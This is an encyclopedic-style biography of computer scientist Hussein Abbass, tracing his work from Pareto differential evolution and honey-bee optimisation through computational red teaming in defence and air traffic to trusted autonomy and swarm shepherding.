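# Hussein Abbass: from evolutionary computation to trusted autonomy at UNSW Canberra

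## Education and work on evolutionary computation, 1990 to 2007

Hussein Abbass is an Egyptian-born Australian computer scientist who studies optimisation, swarms and when people can rely on autonomous machines. Since 2000 he has worked at UNSW Canberra, the University of New South Wales campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy. He became known for his work in evolutionary computation, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) later elected him a Fellow for it.

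### Training and first posts

Abbass received a BA from Cairo University in 1990, according to his website, the source for most of the dates that follow. He stayed for a postgraduate diploma in operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, and won the prize for the top student in 1992. He completed a business degree in 1994. For two of those years he also ran computer systems for Egypt's TV Union. His earliest papers, from 1991, deal with linear programming. One of them, written with M. H. Rasmy and M. M. Labib, proposes a criterion for choosing which variable to bring in next in the simplex method, the standard procedure that moves between corners of the feasible region until no neighbouring corner is better.

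In 1995 Abbass completed a research master's at Cairo on multi-objective constraint logic programming. In constraint logic programming, the user states the conditions a solution must meet, and the system searches for values that satisfy them, abandoning any branch that already breaks a condition. Abbass mostly stopped working on logic programming after the 1990s (a 1999 paper on refitting networks of heat exchangers is a late example), but he continued to work on problems with several competing objectives for the next decade.

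He then went to the University of Edinburgh for an MSc in artificial intelligence, and in 1997 won the Rank Xerox prize for the best master's thesis in the subject. His 2000 PhD thesis at Queensland University of Technology was titled "Computational intelligence techniques for decision making: with applications to the dairy industry". Some of his other publications from this time also dealt with farming. In 1999 he and Michael Towsey edited a volume on artificial intelligence, optimisation and Bayesian methods in agriculture, and they later worked with other colleagues to apply genetic algorithms to a large allocation problem whose conditions change over time.

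Abbass had held a lectureship at Cairo since 1994. In 2000 he moved to UNSW Canberra, where he rose from lecturer through senior lecturer and associate professor to become professor of information technology in 2007, seven years after his doctorate. He spent part of 2003 at Imperial College London on a UNSW fellowship and was a visiting scholar at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 2005. From 2006 he also directed the Canberra campus's defence research centre. Independent records confirm his affiliation, though not each promotion. A conference index lists him in the university's School of Computer Science in Canberra in 2002, and the entry *Hussein A. Abbass* in dblp, the main computer science bibliography, lists him at the same campus.

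### Evolutionary algorithms and Pareto dominance

An evolutionary algorithm searches for good solutions by repeatedly varying a population of candidates and keeping the better ones. A candidate may be a list of thirty numbers that describe a machine part. The program scores every candidate, makes new ones by combining or altering the old, discards those with poor scores, and repeats this for hundreds of generations. It uses only the scores, so it can work where a formula for the slope is missing or useless. But it may need a great many evaluations, and it usually can't guarantee that the final answer is the best one.

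Solutions with a single score are easy to compare. Multi-objective optimisation is the search for good solutions when several objectives conflict, so that no solution is best on all of them. For example, a part should be both cheap and light, but the lightest material is expensive. The field uses a definition named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, in which one solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

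When two objectives are both to be minimised, a solution that scores (2, 2) dominates one that scores (3, 3) because it is lower on both. Neither (1, 4) nor (2, 2) dominates the other, because the first is better on one objective and the second is better on the other. The solutions that no other solution dominates form the Pareto front, and the choice among them is up to the people who have to live with the result.

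An older approach adds the objectives together with weights and minimises the total. The user must choose the weights before seeing the available trade-offs, and the method can miss good compromises. Suppose the only options score (0, 4), (4, 0) and (2.5, 2.5). None dominates another, but no weighting selects the third, because its weighted average is always 2.5 and at least one of the others always averages 2 or less. An evolutionary algorithm maintains a population of solutions, so it can try to spread them along the front and return many trade-offs from one run. Several research groups were building such algorithms around 2000, and Abbass developed one with his UNSW Canberra colleagues Ruhul Sarker and Charles Newton.

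### Pareto differential evolution

At a 2001 conference, Abbass, Sarker and Newton presented Pareto differential evolution (PDE), which extended differential evolution to problems with several objectives. Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price had introduced the original method in the mid-1990s for problems with continuous variables and a single objective. It sets the size and direction of each step by subtracting one member of the population from another. Steps are therefore long while the members are far apart and shorten as they draw together, without the user having to set a schedule.

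1. The program scales every variable to lie between 0 and 1. It draws the starting population at random from a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.15.
2. It scores all the candidates and deletes every dominated one.
3. If more than 50 remain, it thins them. For each survivor it averages the distances to the two nearest neighbours, deletes the survivor with the smallest average, and repeats until 50 are left.
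4. It picks three survivors at random, the first of which is the main parent. For each variable, the child takes either the main parent's value unchanged or a new value: the parent's plus F times the difference between the other two. F is a random number from a bell-shaped distribution around zero.
5. The child enters the population only if it dominates the main parent. Otherwise the program throws it away and picks three parents again. Once the population is back to full size, the cycle returns to step 2.

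Suppose the main parent has the value 0.4 for some variable, the other two parents have 0.7 and 0.5, and F is 0.5. The child's value is then 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.5. If the main parent scored (3, 3) and the child scores (2, 2), the child enters the population. A child scoring (1, 4) does not, because it fails to dominate its parent, even though it may be a useful trade-off. This strict test in step 5 pushes the population towards the front, while the thinning in step 3 keeps the solutions spread out.

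In the 2001 paper, Abbass, Sarker and Newton tested PDE on two standard problems, each with thirty variables and two objectives. In the first problem, the objectives are f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = g × (1 − √(f₁/g)), where g equals 1 plus nine times the average of the other twenty-nine variables. In a random starting population, g is about 5.5. Its best possible value is 1, reached when all twenty-nine variables are zero, and the front is then the curve f₂ = 1 − √f₁. The second problem has a front in separate pieces, so an algorithm can find one piece and miss the rest. They reported that PDE did better on both problems than Eckart Zitzler and Lothar Thiele's Strength Pareto Evolutionary Algorithm, then among the leading methods.

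*The Pareto Differential Evolution Algorithm* (Abbass and Sarker, 2002), a longer journal version, widened the comparison to nine other algorithms on five test problems and described PDE's solutions as "competitive" with theirs. This claim is more modest than the first paper's and probably fairer, since a method that beats a strong rival on two functions may well lose on a third. The group also compared PDE with twelve other algorithms in a book chapter, *Solving Two Multi-Objective Optimization Problems Using Evolutionary Algorithm*, arguing that the field had produced many methods but done little to establish which was best.

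In *The self-adaptive Pareto differential evolution algorithm*, Abbass (2002) noted that PDE's behaviour varied with the crossover and mutation rates, which govern how often and in what way a child differs from its parent. A user with a new problem would not know the right rates, and finding them by trial could take longer than the run itself. Abbass therefore let the rates evolve along with the solutions.

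PDE itself is now mainly of historical interest. NSGA-II, which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002, became the usual choice for problems with two or three objectives, and from 2007 many researchers turned to MOEA/D, which splits a multi-objective problem into many single-objective ones. The use of differential evolution for multi-objective problems has lasted much longer than PDE. A version of MOEA/D that used differential evolution won the 2009 competition on unconstrained multi-objective problems at the field's main congress. Later algorithms also relaxed PDE's strict fifth step. For example, GDE3, from 2005, keeps both parent and child when neither dominates, and trims the population afterwards.

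### Evolved neural networks

Abbass soon applied PDE to neural networks. A network of the kind common around 2000 passes its inputs through a layer of hidden units to an output, and training adjusts the weights on the connections until the outputs match known answers. Backpropagation, the standard training procedure, calculates how the error changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The number of hidden units has to be chosen separately. A network with too few cannot capture the pattern, while one with too many may memorise its training cases and do badly on new ones. In practice, people chose the number by trial and error.

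Abbass treated this as a problem with two objectives, low error and few hidden units. Each candidate in the population is a whole network, with its weights and a set of switches that turn hidden units on or off. PDE produces a child network, brief backpropagation improves it, and the dominance test determines whether it stays. He called the method the memetic Pareto artificial neural network, where "memetic" means that evolution is combined with local improvement. For example, a network with three hidden units and a 3% error dominates one with five hidden units and the same error. Neither it nor a network with six units and a 2.5% error dominates the other, so both survive, and the user can decide whether the lower error justifies doubling the size.

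The best-known application was to breast cancer. Abbass (2002), in *An evolutionary artificial neural networks approach for breast cancer diagnosis*, compared the method with standard backpropagation and with an earlier approach that used evolutionary programming, and found that it generalised better and needed much less computation. The data came from the Wisconsin breast cancer database, a public collection of 699 samples. Each sample has nine attributes, such as clump thickness and uniformity of cell size, scored from 1 to 10, and a label of benign or malignant. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning with Applications in Breast Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis*, gave the method's average accuracy as 98.12%.

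That result was good but not exceptional. The accuracies that Yue and colleagues collected for this database range from 94.36% to 99.90%, and an off-the-shelf general regression network that used no evolution reached 98.80% when its developers trained it on half of the complete records and tested it on the other half. Differences of this size are hard to interpret. Researchers usually drop the 16 samples with missing values, so one percentage point is about seven of the remaining 683 patients, and the studies divide the data in different ways. The nine attributes are also grades that a doctor assigned by looking at the cells, so the data already contain much of the diagnostic skill. The paper's saving in computation is more interesting. Abbass (2003) continued that work in *Speeding up Backpropagation Using Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* and reported shorter training times than with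 gradient-based methods alone.

Abbass and Jason Teo also used PDE to evolve neural controllers for a four-legged robot in a physics simulator, again with two objectives: the distance it walked and the number of hidden units its controller needed. They published two papers on this work in leading evolutionary computation journals, in 2004 and 2005. The second paper used the trade-offs between these objectives to discuss how complex a controller must be for a given body.

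Bob McKay worked with Abbass on committees of networks that vote on an answer. Such a committee helps only if its members make different mistakes. Three classifiers that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, give a correct majority in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases, whereas three that always fail together are still right only 80% of the time. In 2001, McKay and Abbass proposed a way to encourage such differences during training. With M. H. Nguyen, they later studied when to stop evolving a committee and how to divide a problem among its members. A Pareto front of networks can also serve as a committee, and Abbass explored this possibility with Yaochu Jin in a 2006 book chapter. Sarker and Newton, who also worked on PDE, edited two books with Abbass on heuristic methods for data mining, in 2001 and 2002.

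Backpropagation has since displaced evolution as the usual way of training weights. On fast parallel processors, it now trains networks with billions of weights, far more than these evolutionary methods could handle. Automated searches for network designs still trade accuracy against size, and some use multi-objective evolutionary algorithms to choose the structure and backpropagation to train the weights.

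### Marriage in honey bees optimisation

In 2001, the same year as PDE, Abbass introduced a second method of a quite different kind. Marriage in honey bees optimisation, or MBO, takes its model from the mating flight of a queen bee. A queen stands for a good solution. She sets out with a certain speed and energy and meets drones, which are other candidate solutions, and she mates with each with probability

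P = e^(−Δ/S)

where Δ is the absolute difference in quality between queen and drone and S is her current speed. After every step the program multiplies her speed by a factor below 1 and reduces her energy by a fixed amount.

If Δ is 5, the probability is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, at speed 10 and e^(−2.5), or about 8%, once her speed has dropped to 2. The queen therefore accepts almost any drone early in the flight and later only those close to her own quality. She returns to the nest when her energy runs out or her sperm store is full. The program crosses her with the stored drones to produce a brood, mutates the young, and improves them with "workers", which are ordinary local search procedures. If the best of the brood is better than the worst queen, it replaces her. A new round of flights then begins.

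Abbass tested the method on 3-SAT, a problem in which true-or-false variables must be set to satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause gives three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". His fifty test cases each had 50 variables and 215 clauses. He chose this ratio of 4.3 clauses per variable because hard cases cluster around it. With far fewer clauses, nearly every random case is easy to solve, and with far more, nearly every case has no solution. MBO did better than WalkSAT, a strong local search program of the time that repeatedly picks an unsatisfied clause and flips one of its variables. Abbass wrote that performance on 3-SAT was secondary to his main purpose, which was to study how the model behaved as he changed the number of queens, the size of the sperm store and the number of young.

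After the bee, researchers modelled optimisation methods on many other animals. By 2009 there were enough bee methods alone for a survey, Karaboga and Akay's *Algorithms simulating bee swarm intelligence*. In 2015 Kenneth Sörensen, an operations researcher at the University of Antwerp, attacked this trend in "Metaheuristics – the metaphor exposed". He argued that a stream of supposedly new search methods, modelled on insects, water or musicians, was leading the field away from scientific rigour. A new vocabulary hides how closely a method resembles an old one, and researchers then treat better results on a few benchmark problems as evidence of a new idea, without showing which component produced them. One of his examples was harmony search, which is modelled on improvising musicians. Dennis Weyland had shown it to be a special case of evolution strategies, a technique from the 1960s and 1970s.

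Much of this applies to MBO. Most of its vocabulary translates directly into terms that were standard before 2001:

| Term in MBO | Standard equivalent |
|---|---|
| Queen | One of the best solutions so far |
| Drone | Candidate for recombination |
| Mating probability | Acceptance rule in the style of simulated annealing |
| Sperm store | Mating pool |
| Brood | Offspring from crossover and mutation |
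| Worker | Local search procedure |

MBO is in effect a genetic algorithm with local search and an unusual rule for choosing mates. The comparison with WalkSAT does not show how much of the gain came from the bee-inspired mating and how much from the workers, which were established kinds of search. The queen's rule for choosing drones has a biological rationale, but it uses the absolute difference in fitness, so it rejects a drone much better than the queen as readily as one much worse. Conventional simulated annealing always accepts an improvement and applies the probability only to a change for the worse. In *A true annealing approach to the marriage in honey-bees optimization algorithm*, Teo and Abbass (2003) replaced the queen's rule with a conventional annealing rule, tested it on hard random 3-SAT problems, and found that performance improved significantly.

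The criticism fits MBO less well in two respects. Abbass published it before most of the work Sörensen had in mind, and he set out to examine the model's behaviour, which is closer to what Sörensen wanted than simply comparing algorithms' performance. The criticism hardly applies to PDE, because its steps are simple vector arithmetic that anyone can compare with other methods.

MBO had no influence on 3-SAT solving, where the dominant solvers now use each contradiction they meet to derive a new clause that rules it out in future. Dariane and Farahmandfar (2013), in *A comparative study of marriage in honey bees optimisation (MBO) algorithm*, applied it to operating a system of several reservoirs, and other researchers have used related algorithms for university timetables and the travelling salesman problem. Abbass returned to MBO in 2021, in a chapter with Jing Liu, Sreenatha Anavatti and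 Matthew Garratt that adapts it to continuous variables.

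## Defence risk analysis and air traffic research, 2004 to 2015

Because UNSW Canberra is at a military academy, Abbass had a steady supply of problems with conflicting objectives. In 2002 he and Sarker worked with an industry study group on the vehicles and trailers that the Australian Defence Force would need in future. A planner can directly calculate the cost of such a fleet, but not its value in a war, which also depends on what the enemy does. From 2004 Abbass, Sarker and Ang Yang published a series of papers on simulated battles, treating the search for weaknesses in a plan as an optimisation problem.

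From March 2006 to December 2010, Abbass directed the Defence and Security Applications Research Centre at the Canberra campus. The centre's work included a 2008 review of almost forty software tools that help a military decide what forces and equipment to acquire (Wheeler, 2012, *Moving Forward with Computational Red Teaming*). The centre did the review for the Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO), the Australian defence department's research agency.

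In 2006 Abbass and his colleague Michael Barlow also began a three-year project on defence and security risk, with A$306,000 from the Australian Research Council. They used agent-based distillations, deliberately simple combat models in which each soldier or vehicle is an agent with a few rules, such as "move towards the objective" or "stay near friends". Modellers trade detail for speed and look for patterns that no single rule specifies, such as an unplanned encirclement. Barlow had published one such program, CROCADILE, in 2002. Yang, Abbass and Sarker published another in 2005, WISDOM-II, which models a force as a set of networks.

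### Computational red teaming

In a red-teaming exercise, some participants play the opponent and try to defeat a plan before anyone has to rely on it. The name comes from American war games during the Cold War, in which blue stood for the United States and red for the Soviet Union. Wheeler argued that the essential element is the challenge rather than the enemy, so red can also stand for a disease, a flood or arctic frost.

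In *Computational Red Teaming*, a book with a 2015 imprint, Abbass (2014) took red teaming outside the military, with examples from job interviews to cyber operations. He describes red teaming as an art in which an organisation role-plays an attack on itself to test its assets, plans and even its culture. He treats computational red teaming (CRT) as the corresponding science and defines it as "Risk Analytics and Challenge Analytics". Risk analytics examines how uncertainty affects an organisation's objectives, and challenge analytics examines how to deliberately test its technologies and plans. He also proposes a "Shadow CRT Machine", a system that runs alongside a real operation, looks for threats to it and suggests remedies.

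These definitions include little detail about method. *Computational Red Teaming* (2011), an earlier article that Abbass wrote with Axel Bender and two others, describes the technique as a combination of search methods, such as evolutionary algorithms, with multi-agent simulations.

If blue plans to hold a bridge with thirty soldiers, the analyst encodes a red attack as a list of numbers: the number of attackers, their starting positions, and how strongly each one tends towards the bridge or towards its comrades. The program simulates the battle and scores the attack by blue's losses. An evolutionary algorithm uses these scores to produce more damaging attacks. The surviving attacks show where the plan is weak, and the analyst can change the plan and start again. If a second objective is to keep red's force small, the search returns a Pareto front that runs from attacks with few attackers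 to larger, more destructive ones.

Combat models involve chance, so the same attack may succeed in one run and fail in the next. Yang, Abbass and Sarker (2008), in *How Hard Is It To Red Team?*, a chapter that first appeared in 2005, made what they called a first attempt to describe how difficult the search for successful attacks is under these conditions. For example, if one attack breaks the defence in 55% of battles and another in 50%, the weaker attack will look better about a quarter of the time after 100 runs of each. With 800 runs of each, that falls to about 2%. An evolutionary search may have to score thousands of attacks, so this many runs are practical only if each battle takes very little time, which is a good reason to use simple models.

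Wheeler traced the term "computational red teaming" to a 2006 paper by Yang, Abbass and Sarker, based partly on statements by Abbass and Barlow. Upton and McDonald had already written about a similar idea, automated red teaming with evolutionary algorithms, in 2003. Wheeler defines the term much more broadly, to include any analytic tool that helps a red team, even a database.

It is less clear how much the armed forces used the method. DSTO had run a programme on it since 2009 for the task force that dealt with improvised bombs, and had commissioned research papers from four universities, including one by Abbass and Barlow. But in 2012 Wheeler was still recommending a small prototype to demonstrate the concept, which suggests the method was not close to routine use.

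### Air traffic and the ATOMS simulator

Abbass applied the same approach to civil aviation. From 2008 to 2013, the experimental centre of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, funded a project titled "Using military scenarios to assess risk in civil Air Traffic Management scenarios". Abbass puts the grant at €167,000 and lists Chris Lokan, another UNSW Canberra computer scientist, among the investigators.

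The work needed a simulator that the group could run repeatedly and alter at will. Sameer Alam, a research associate with Abbass from 2007 to 2012, published one with Abbass and Barlow in 2008, called the Air Traffic Operations and Management Simulator (ATOMS). Alam also devised a way to encode a traffic scenario, with aircraft positions and times, so that an evolutionary algorithm could vary it. The group used this to test conflict-detection algorithms, which warn when two aircraft are going to pass too close. The evolutionary algorithm produced scenarios in which a detection algorithm failed, and the researchers looked for patterns in the failures. If they could predict which detection algorithm was least likely to fail in a given situation, they could combine several into a more reliable system.

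In a continuous descent approach, an aircraft descends steadily instead of in steps, which saves fuel but makes it harder to match arrivals to the available runways, taxiways and gates. In *Discovering Delay Patterns in Arrival Traffic with Dynamic Continuous Descent Approaches*, Alam, Zhao and colleagues used co-evolution to search for patterns of delay. Co-evolution is a form of evolutionary search in which each candidate's score depends on other candidates evolving at the same time.

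### Tipping points in collision risk

Aviation authorities judge an airspace partly by its estimated collision risk. At cruising heights, aircraft may fly only 1,000 feet above one another, and small altimeter errors can reduce that gap. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets a target level of safety of at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour from such errors. It counts a mid-air collision as two accidents, so the limit is one collision in 800 million flight hours.

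Nobody can measure a risk that small by waiting for collisions, so analysts calculate it. Tang, Alam and Abbass (2019), in *An Airspace Collision Risk Simulator for Safety Assessment*, give the standard model, which in simplified form is

N = 2 × P₁ × P₂ × n × K

where N is the expected number of accidents per flight hour, P₁ is the probability that two aircraft on neighbouring levels overlap vertically, and P₂ is the probability that they overlap sideways. The term n measures how often aircraft on neighbouring levels pass each other, and K adjusts for their speeds and dimensions.

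*What can make an airspace unsafe?* (2012), a conference paper from the group's collision-risk work, used evolutionary search to find the events that create collision risk. The researchers varied the flight events that follow from a controller's instructions, such as climbs and turns. They ran each altered scenario in a detailed air traffic simulator, calculated its collision risk and compared the result with the target level of safety. The search favoured changes that raised the risk.

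They found that a few flight events could turn a scenario that met the target into one that did not. Climbs and turns contributed most, especially when aircraft were entering or leaving a sector, the block of airspace that one controller or team handles. Under the formula, if a scenario has a risk of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ and a handful of climbs doubles n, the risk rises to 3 × 10⁻⁹, which is over the limit even though every aircraft has followed its instructions.

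In 2013 Alam, Lokan, Abbass and three others published a journal article on these thresholds, which they called "tipping points". The work is useful in practice because it points to particular manoeuvres in particular places, which an average over the whole airspace cannot do. But because an evolutionary search deliberately looks for bad combinations, it can show only that they exist and what they have in common, not how often they would occur on an ordinary day.

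### How far simulation carries over

In his book, Abbass uses three terms to explain how detailed a simulation should be, and Tang and colleagues restate them. Resolution is the level of detail at which an analyst looks at a system. Abstraction is the level of detail at which a model represents it, and fidelity is how closely the simulation matches the real system. Higher fidelity takes more computing time, so the right level depends on the question being studied. The 2019 simulator, for example, leaves out how aircraft roll and pitch because the risk calculation needs only their positions and speeds.

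This is sensible advice about choosing a model, but it does not show that the model's results are right. At one collision in 800 million hours, there will almost never be enough real accidents to check the estimate. The 2019 simulator also covers only technical height errors, so its figures leave out the risk from failures of coordination between people, which can take aircraft much further from their assigned level.

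To study how a controller handles a conflict, researchers may design one into the traffic in a live experiment, but the controller may notice it early and remove it. In 2013, Amin, Tang and colleagues addressed this problem in *Computational Red Teaming for Correction of Traffic Events* with a program designed to work against the controller. Jiangjun Tang, the second author, worked with Abbass on air traffic for more than a decade.

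The program runs a fast simulation in the background to predict how many conflicts will occur. It counts a conflict when two aircraft come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. It sorts conflicts into four groups by angle, from one aircraft following another to a head-on approach. If the target is two conflicts in each group and the forecast is 1, 2, 4 and 2, the total deviation is 1 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 3.

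Differential evolution, the method behind PDE, then searches for pilot requests that would bring this figure to zero. A pilot may ask to change height, arrive earlier or later, avoid an area or skip a waypoint. The people playing the pilots and neighbouring controllers pass these on as normal requests. The program met its targets in six test set-ups, although it could not restore an event when too little of the session remained. Its background simulation also approves every request instantly, while a real controller may refuse.

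### Recording controllers' brain activity

Abbass had meanwhile begun to study the controllers themselves. Between 2011 and 2013 his team included specialists in neuroscience, linguistics and psychology. With Mohamed Ellejmi and Stephen Kirby of Eurocontrol, he proposed "brain traffic integration", in which a computer would monitor a controller's mental state and adapt the automation to it. The computer would use electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. If the signals showed overload, for example, the system could take over part of the work. This interest in how people and machines share a task led to his later work on trusted autonomy.

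In *Visual and auditory reaction time for air traffic controllers*, Abbass, Tang and colleagues (2014) tested a more basic part of the idea. They recruited five male controllers, who averaged 52.5 years of age and 18 years of experience. Each wore a cap with 19 electrodes and did a six-minute task in which the number 1 or 2 appeared on a screen or came from a loudspeaker. He had to click a mouse for every 1 and do nothing for a 2. The researchers divided the session into half-minute blocks, discarded the first and last, and varied the share of 1s between 20% and 80% in the other ten.

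All five controllers reacted faster to sounds than to images. On average, correct responses took about 230 milliseconds for a spoken target and 344 for a visual one, although the controllers were more accurate with the visual targets. Mistaken clicks were faster still, but the times varied so much that the significance test was inconclusive. For one controller, the standard deviation for spoken targets (181 milliseconds) was larger than the mean (178). The design may explain part of this spread. With only 10 milliseconds between stimuli, a slow response to one number could have counted as a very fast response to the next.

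The EEG results are harder to interpret. Theta power (4 to 8 cycles per second) at the front of the head had a correlation of about 0.6 with correct responses to visual targets, but nearly 0.7 with missed visual targets. Alpha power (8 to 12 cycles per second) at two points along the midline of the head was strongly correlated only with misses, at 0.61 and 0.66, so Abbass and colleagues suggested that it might help to detect errors. They found no strong correlations for the spoken targets.

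Theta power rose with both hits and misses, which makes it a poor alarm. If the researchers counted hits and misses rather than calculating rates, blocks with more targets would tend to contain more of both, and theta power may partly have followed the number of targets. Five people with ten blocks each provide only fifty block averages, and averages from the same person are not independent. Some of the correlation could come from lasting differences between the men, such as skull thickness, which affects EEG power.

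Abbass and colleagues concluded that too many visual cues could overload controllers and that EEG could help to monitor their workload. The claim about overload goes well beyond what a test with single digits and no traffic can show, and they called for workload studies to examine it. The alpha result makes the EEG idea worth pursuing, but it would need a test with more controllers handling realistic traffic. They had collected such data in a much larger experiment that included the reaction task, and planned to compare those data with the reaction task results.

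## Trusted autonomy and human-swarm teaming, 2014 to 2026

Abbass's air traffic research led him to ask more generally when a person should hand a task to a machine, and when either of them should take it back. He studied this question under the name "trusted autonomy", a term that the computer scientists Huhns and Buell had introduced in 2002 for software agents on the internet. He applied his ideas mainly to swarms, which are large groups of simple robots or software agents that one person may have to direct.

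### Trust and trustworthiness

*Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) describes trust as a social contract. The truster delegates a task and accepts the risk that the trustee will fail to do it. The trustee accepts the task and promises, explicitly or implicitly, to be trustworthy. Eleni Petraki works on language at the University of Canberra. Co-author Kathryn Merrick, who now publishes as Kathryn Kasmarik, works at UNSW Canberra on computational motivation, which gives machines motives such as curiosity.

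They also present trust as a game. If the truster does not delegate, both parties get 0. If the truster delegates and the trustee does the job, the truster gets G and the trustee gets Z. If the trustee defects, the truster loses R and the trustee gets W, which is more than Z. Suppose G is 3, Z is 2, R is 5 and W is 4. Cooperation gives the pair a total of 5 and defection gives them −1, but the trustee still does better by defecting. A truster who looks only at the average result should delegate only if the chance that the trustee does the job is above 5/8.

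The truster gives trust, and the amount depends on what is at stake. Trustworthiness is a quality of the trustee, who earns it by doing the job despite a temptation to defect. A manager who asks a very trustworthy colleague to post an unimportant letter needs little trust, because little can go wrong.

People's trust in an automated aid often doesn't match how well it performs. Abbass and his co-authors cite experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people new to an aid tended to trust it too much. After using it, they trusted it too little, even when it outperformed them. Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own eliminated this underuse.

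Abbass and colleagues define autonomy as the freedom to make decisions according to one's internal laws and values, within the limits of the environment and sometimes in spite of them. In their definition of trusted autonomy, an autonomous agent willingly makes itself vulnerable by delegating a task to itself or to another autonomous agent. The receiving agent must at least be able to evaluate the task, accept it and communicate whether it can do it, so a drone that only executes orders does not qualify.

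Abbass edited *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* (2018) with Jason Scholz and Darryn Reid, two scientists from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, the successor to DSTO. In their introduction, they explain autonomy through intent, capability and awareness. For example, a drone meant to fly at 100 metres measures its height as 80 and uses its motors to climb. They also argue that trust must go both ways, so a machine needs some way to judge the people it works with. They describe trustworthiness as necessary but not sufficient for people to trust a machine. This is reasonable as a standard for justified trust, but Dzindolet's experiments show that people also trust machines that have not earned it.

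Some philosophers object that "trust" is the wrong word for reliance on a machine. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed. Someone who relies on a shelf may be disappointed when it collapses, but not betrayed. Mark Ryan argued similarly in 2020 that people can rely on AI systems but not trust them, because the systems have no emotions and cannot be held responsible.

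The 2015 paper concedes much of this. It says that a person has only "confidence" in a machine that does not understand trust, and that people blame the manufacturer when such a machine fails. It reserves "trust" for machines with their own concept of trust, but calls this a guiding principle and accepts that other researchers may disagree. This reply is consistent, but it excludes almost every machine in use from being trusted. It also makes free will a condition of trust without explaining how to test a machine for it. The paper departs from its own distinction by counting existing surgical and teaching robots among trusted autonomous systems.

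### Dividing work between people and machines

The 2015 paper also introduced "cognitive-cyber symbiosis", a network in which each node is a person or a machine and each link is a relationship in a particular context. Two nodes can have several links. For example, a mother who manages the business where her child works has two relationships with the child, each with its own rules.

*Social Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (Abbass, 2019) describes a program called an e-cookie that would manage such a relationship. If an AI system recommends moves to a chess player, the e-cookie monitors both of them and changes what each does, without playing chess itself. It monitors the player through signals such as EEG, heart rate and eye movements. It can transfer some of the machine's functions to the person if someone hacks the machine, or transfer functions to the machine if the person's identity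 looks suspicious. The design develops the earlier idea of adapting automation to controllers' brain activity, and it also depends on reliable measurements of a person's mental state. The paper does not test a working e-cookie.

Abbass divides a job into functions and considers whether a person or a machine should perform each one. Designers can decide this in advance by giving each function to whichever does it better, by automating everything possible and leaving people the rest, or by automating only where it saves money. But a good choice at the start of a mission may be a bad one later, and the functions left to people may be dull. Adaptive methods therefore move functions between people and machines during the job, in response to a critical event or to measured or predicted workload.

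Someone must also have the authority to approve the change. Abbass bases this authority on the time available, the skill to judge the situation and the severity of the consequences. If an autopilot detects bad weather five minutes ahead, a pilot has time to understand the problem and take control, but five seconds' warning is too short. A passenger in a self-driving car should choose the destination, but the car has to react to a sudden obstacle. Abbass concludes that people will always take part in some of the decisions that influence an AI system. However, he rates human control as low when the AI interprets the data, makes the decision and can carry it out, and a person only authorises it.

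He then treats trust as exposure to a vulnerability that depends on the trustee's capability, opportunity and intent. If the machine's intent matches the person's, the aim is to balance what the machine can do with what it is allowed to do. The machine will disappoint people if it has more freedom than ability, and is underused if it has less.

Abbass also proposes a measure of autonomy:

autonomy level = 100 × (total weight of the functions implemented) / (total weight of the functions the mission needs)

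The weights reflect how critical each function is and how much skill it takes. If a mission needs functions with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the machine has the first two, its autonomy level is 70%. The measure is easy to use early in a design, but it does not fit his own definition well. He defines the level of autonomy as the freedom and authority that people give the machine, while the measure counts what engineers have built, which is closer to capability.

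### Transparency in a swarm

A person directing a swarm has to understand what it is doing without following every robot. In *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture* (2021), Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues, including Abbass and Aya Hussein, treat transparency as the overall aim and divide it into interpretability, explainability and predictability. Hussein completed a PhD on human-swarm teaming at UNSW Canberra in 2020, according to her biography in *Swarm Analytics* (2022).

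Interpretability means that a statement in one language can be translated into another. A robot sheepdog, for instance, translates a list of velocities into "I am moving to the far side of the paddock". For explainability, it adds the reason, "because one sheep has left the flock". For predictability, it tells the person what to expect, "when it is back, I will drive them all to the gate". The robot also has to choose how much of this to say, because a constant stream of messages would overload the person.

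The person may still be unable to use this information. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of the ethics of human-swarm teaming in emergencies, warns of a "transparency fallacy". A dashboard may show confidence scores and reasons and still leave the operator unable to check or correct a classification. Abbass's three requirements cover the flow of information, so a designer would also have to give the operator the time and authority to act on it.

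### How shepherding works

Abbass's main method for guiding a swarm is shepherding, in which one or a few agents steer many others as a sheepdog steers sheep. In *A Comprehensive Review of Shepherding as a Bio-inspired Swarm-Robotics Guidance Approach* (2019), Long, Sammut and co-authors, including Abbass and his UNSW Canberra colleague Matthew Garratt, trace the technique to research in the 1990s, including work on a robot that herded live ducks.

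Many models build on one that Daniel Strömbom and colleagues published in 2014. A version that Abbass's group uses works roughly as follows:

1. Each sheep agent checks whether a dog is within its sensing range. If not, it makes small random movements.
2. If a dog is near, the sheep combines several pulls and pushes: away from the dog, towards the centre of its neighbours, and away from any sheep that is too close. It adds some of its previous movement and a little randomness, then takes a step.
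3. The dog agent calculates the centre of the whole flock and checks whether every sheep is within a set radius of it.
4. If any sheep is outside the radius, the dog collects. It goes to a point just beyond the furthest stray, on the side away from the flock, and pushes the stray back towards the centre.
5. If all the sheep are inside the radius, the dog drives. It goes to a point behind the flock, on the opposite side from the goal, and pushes the flock forward.
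6. The cycle repeats until the flock reaches the goal.

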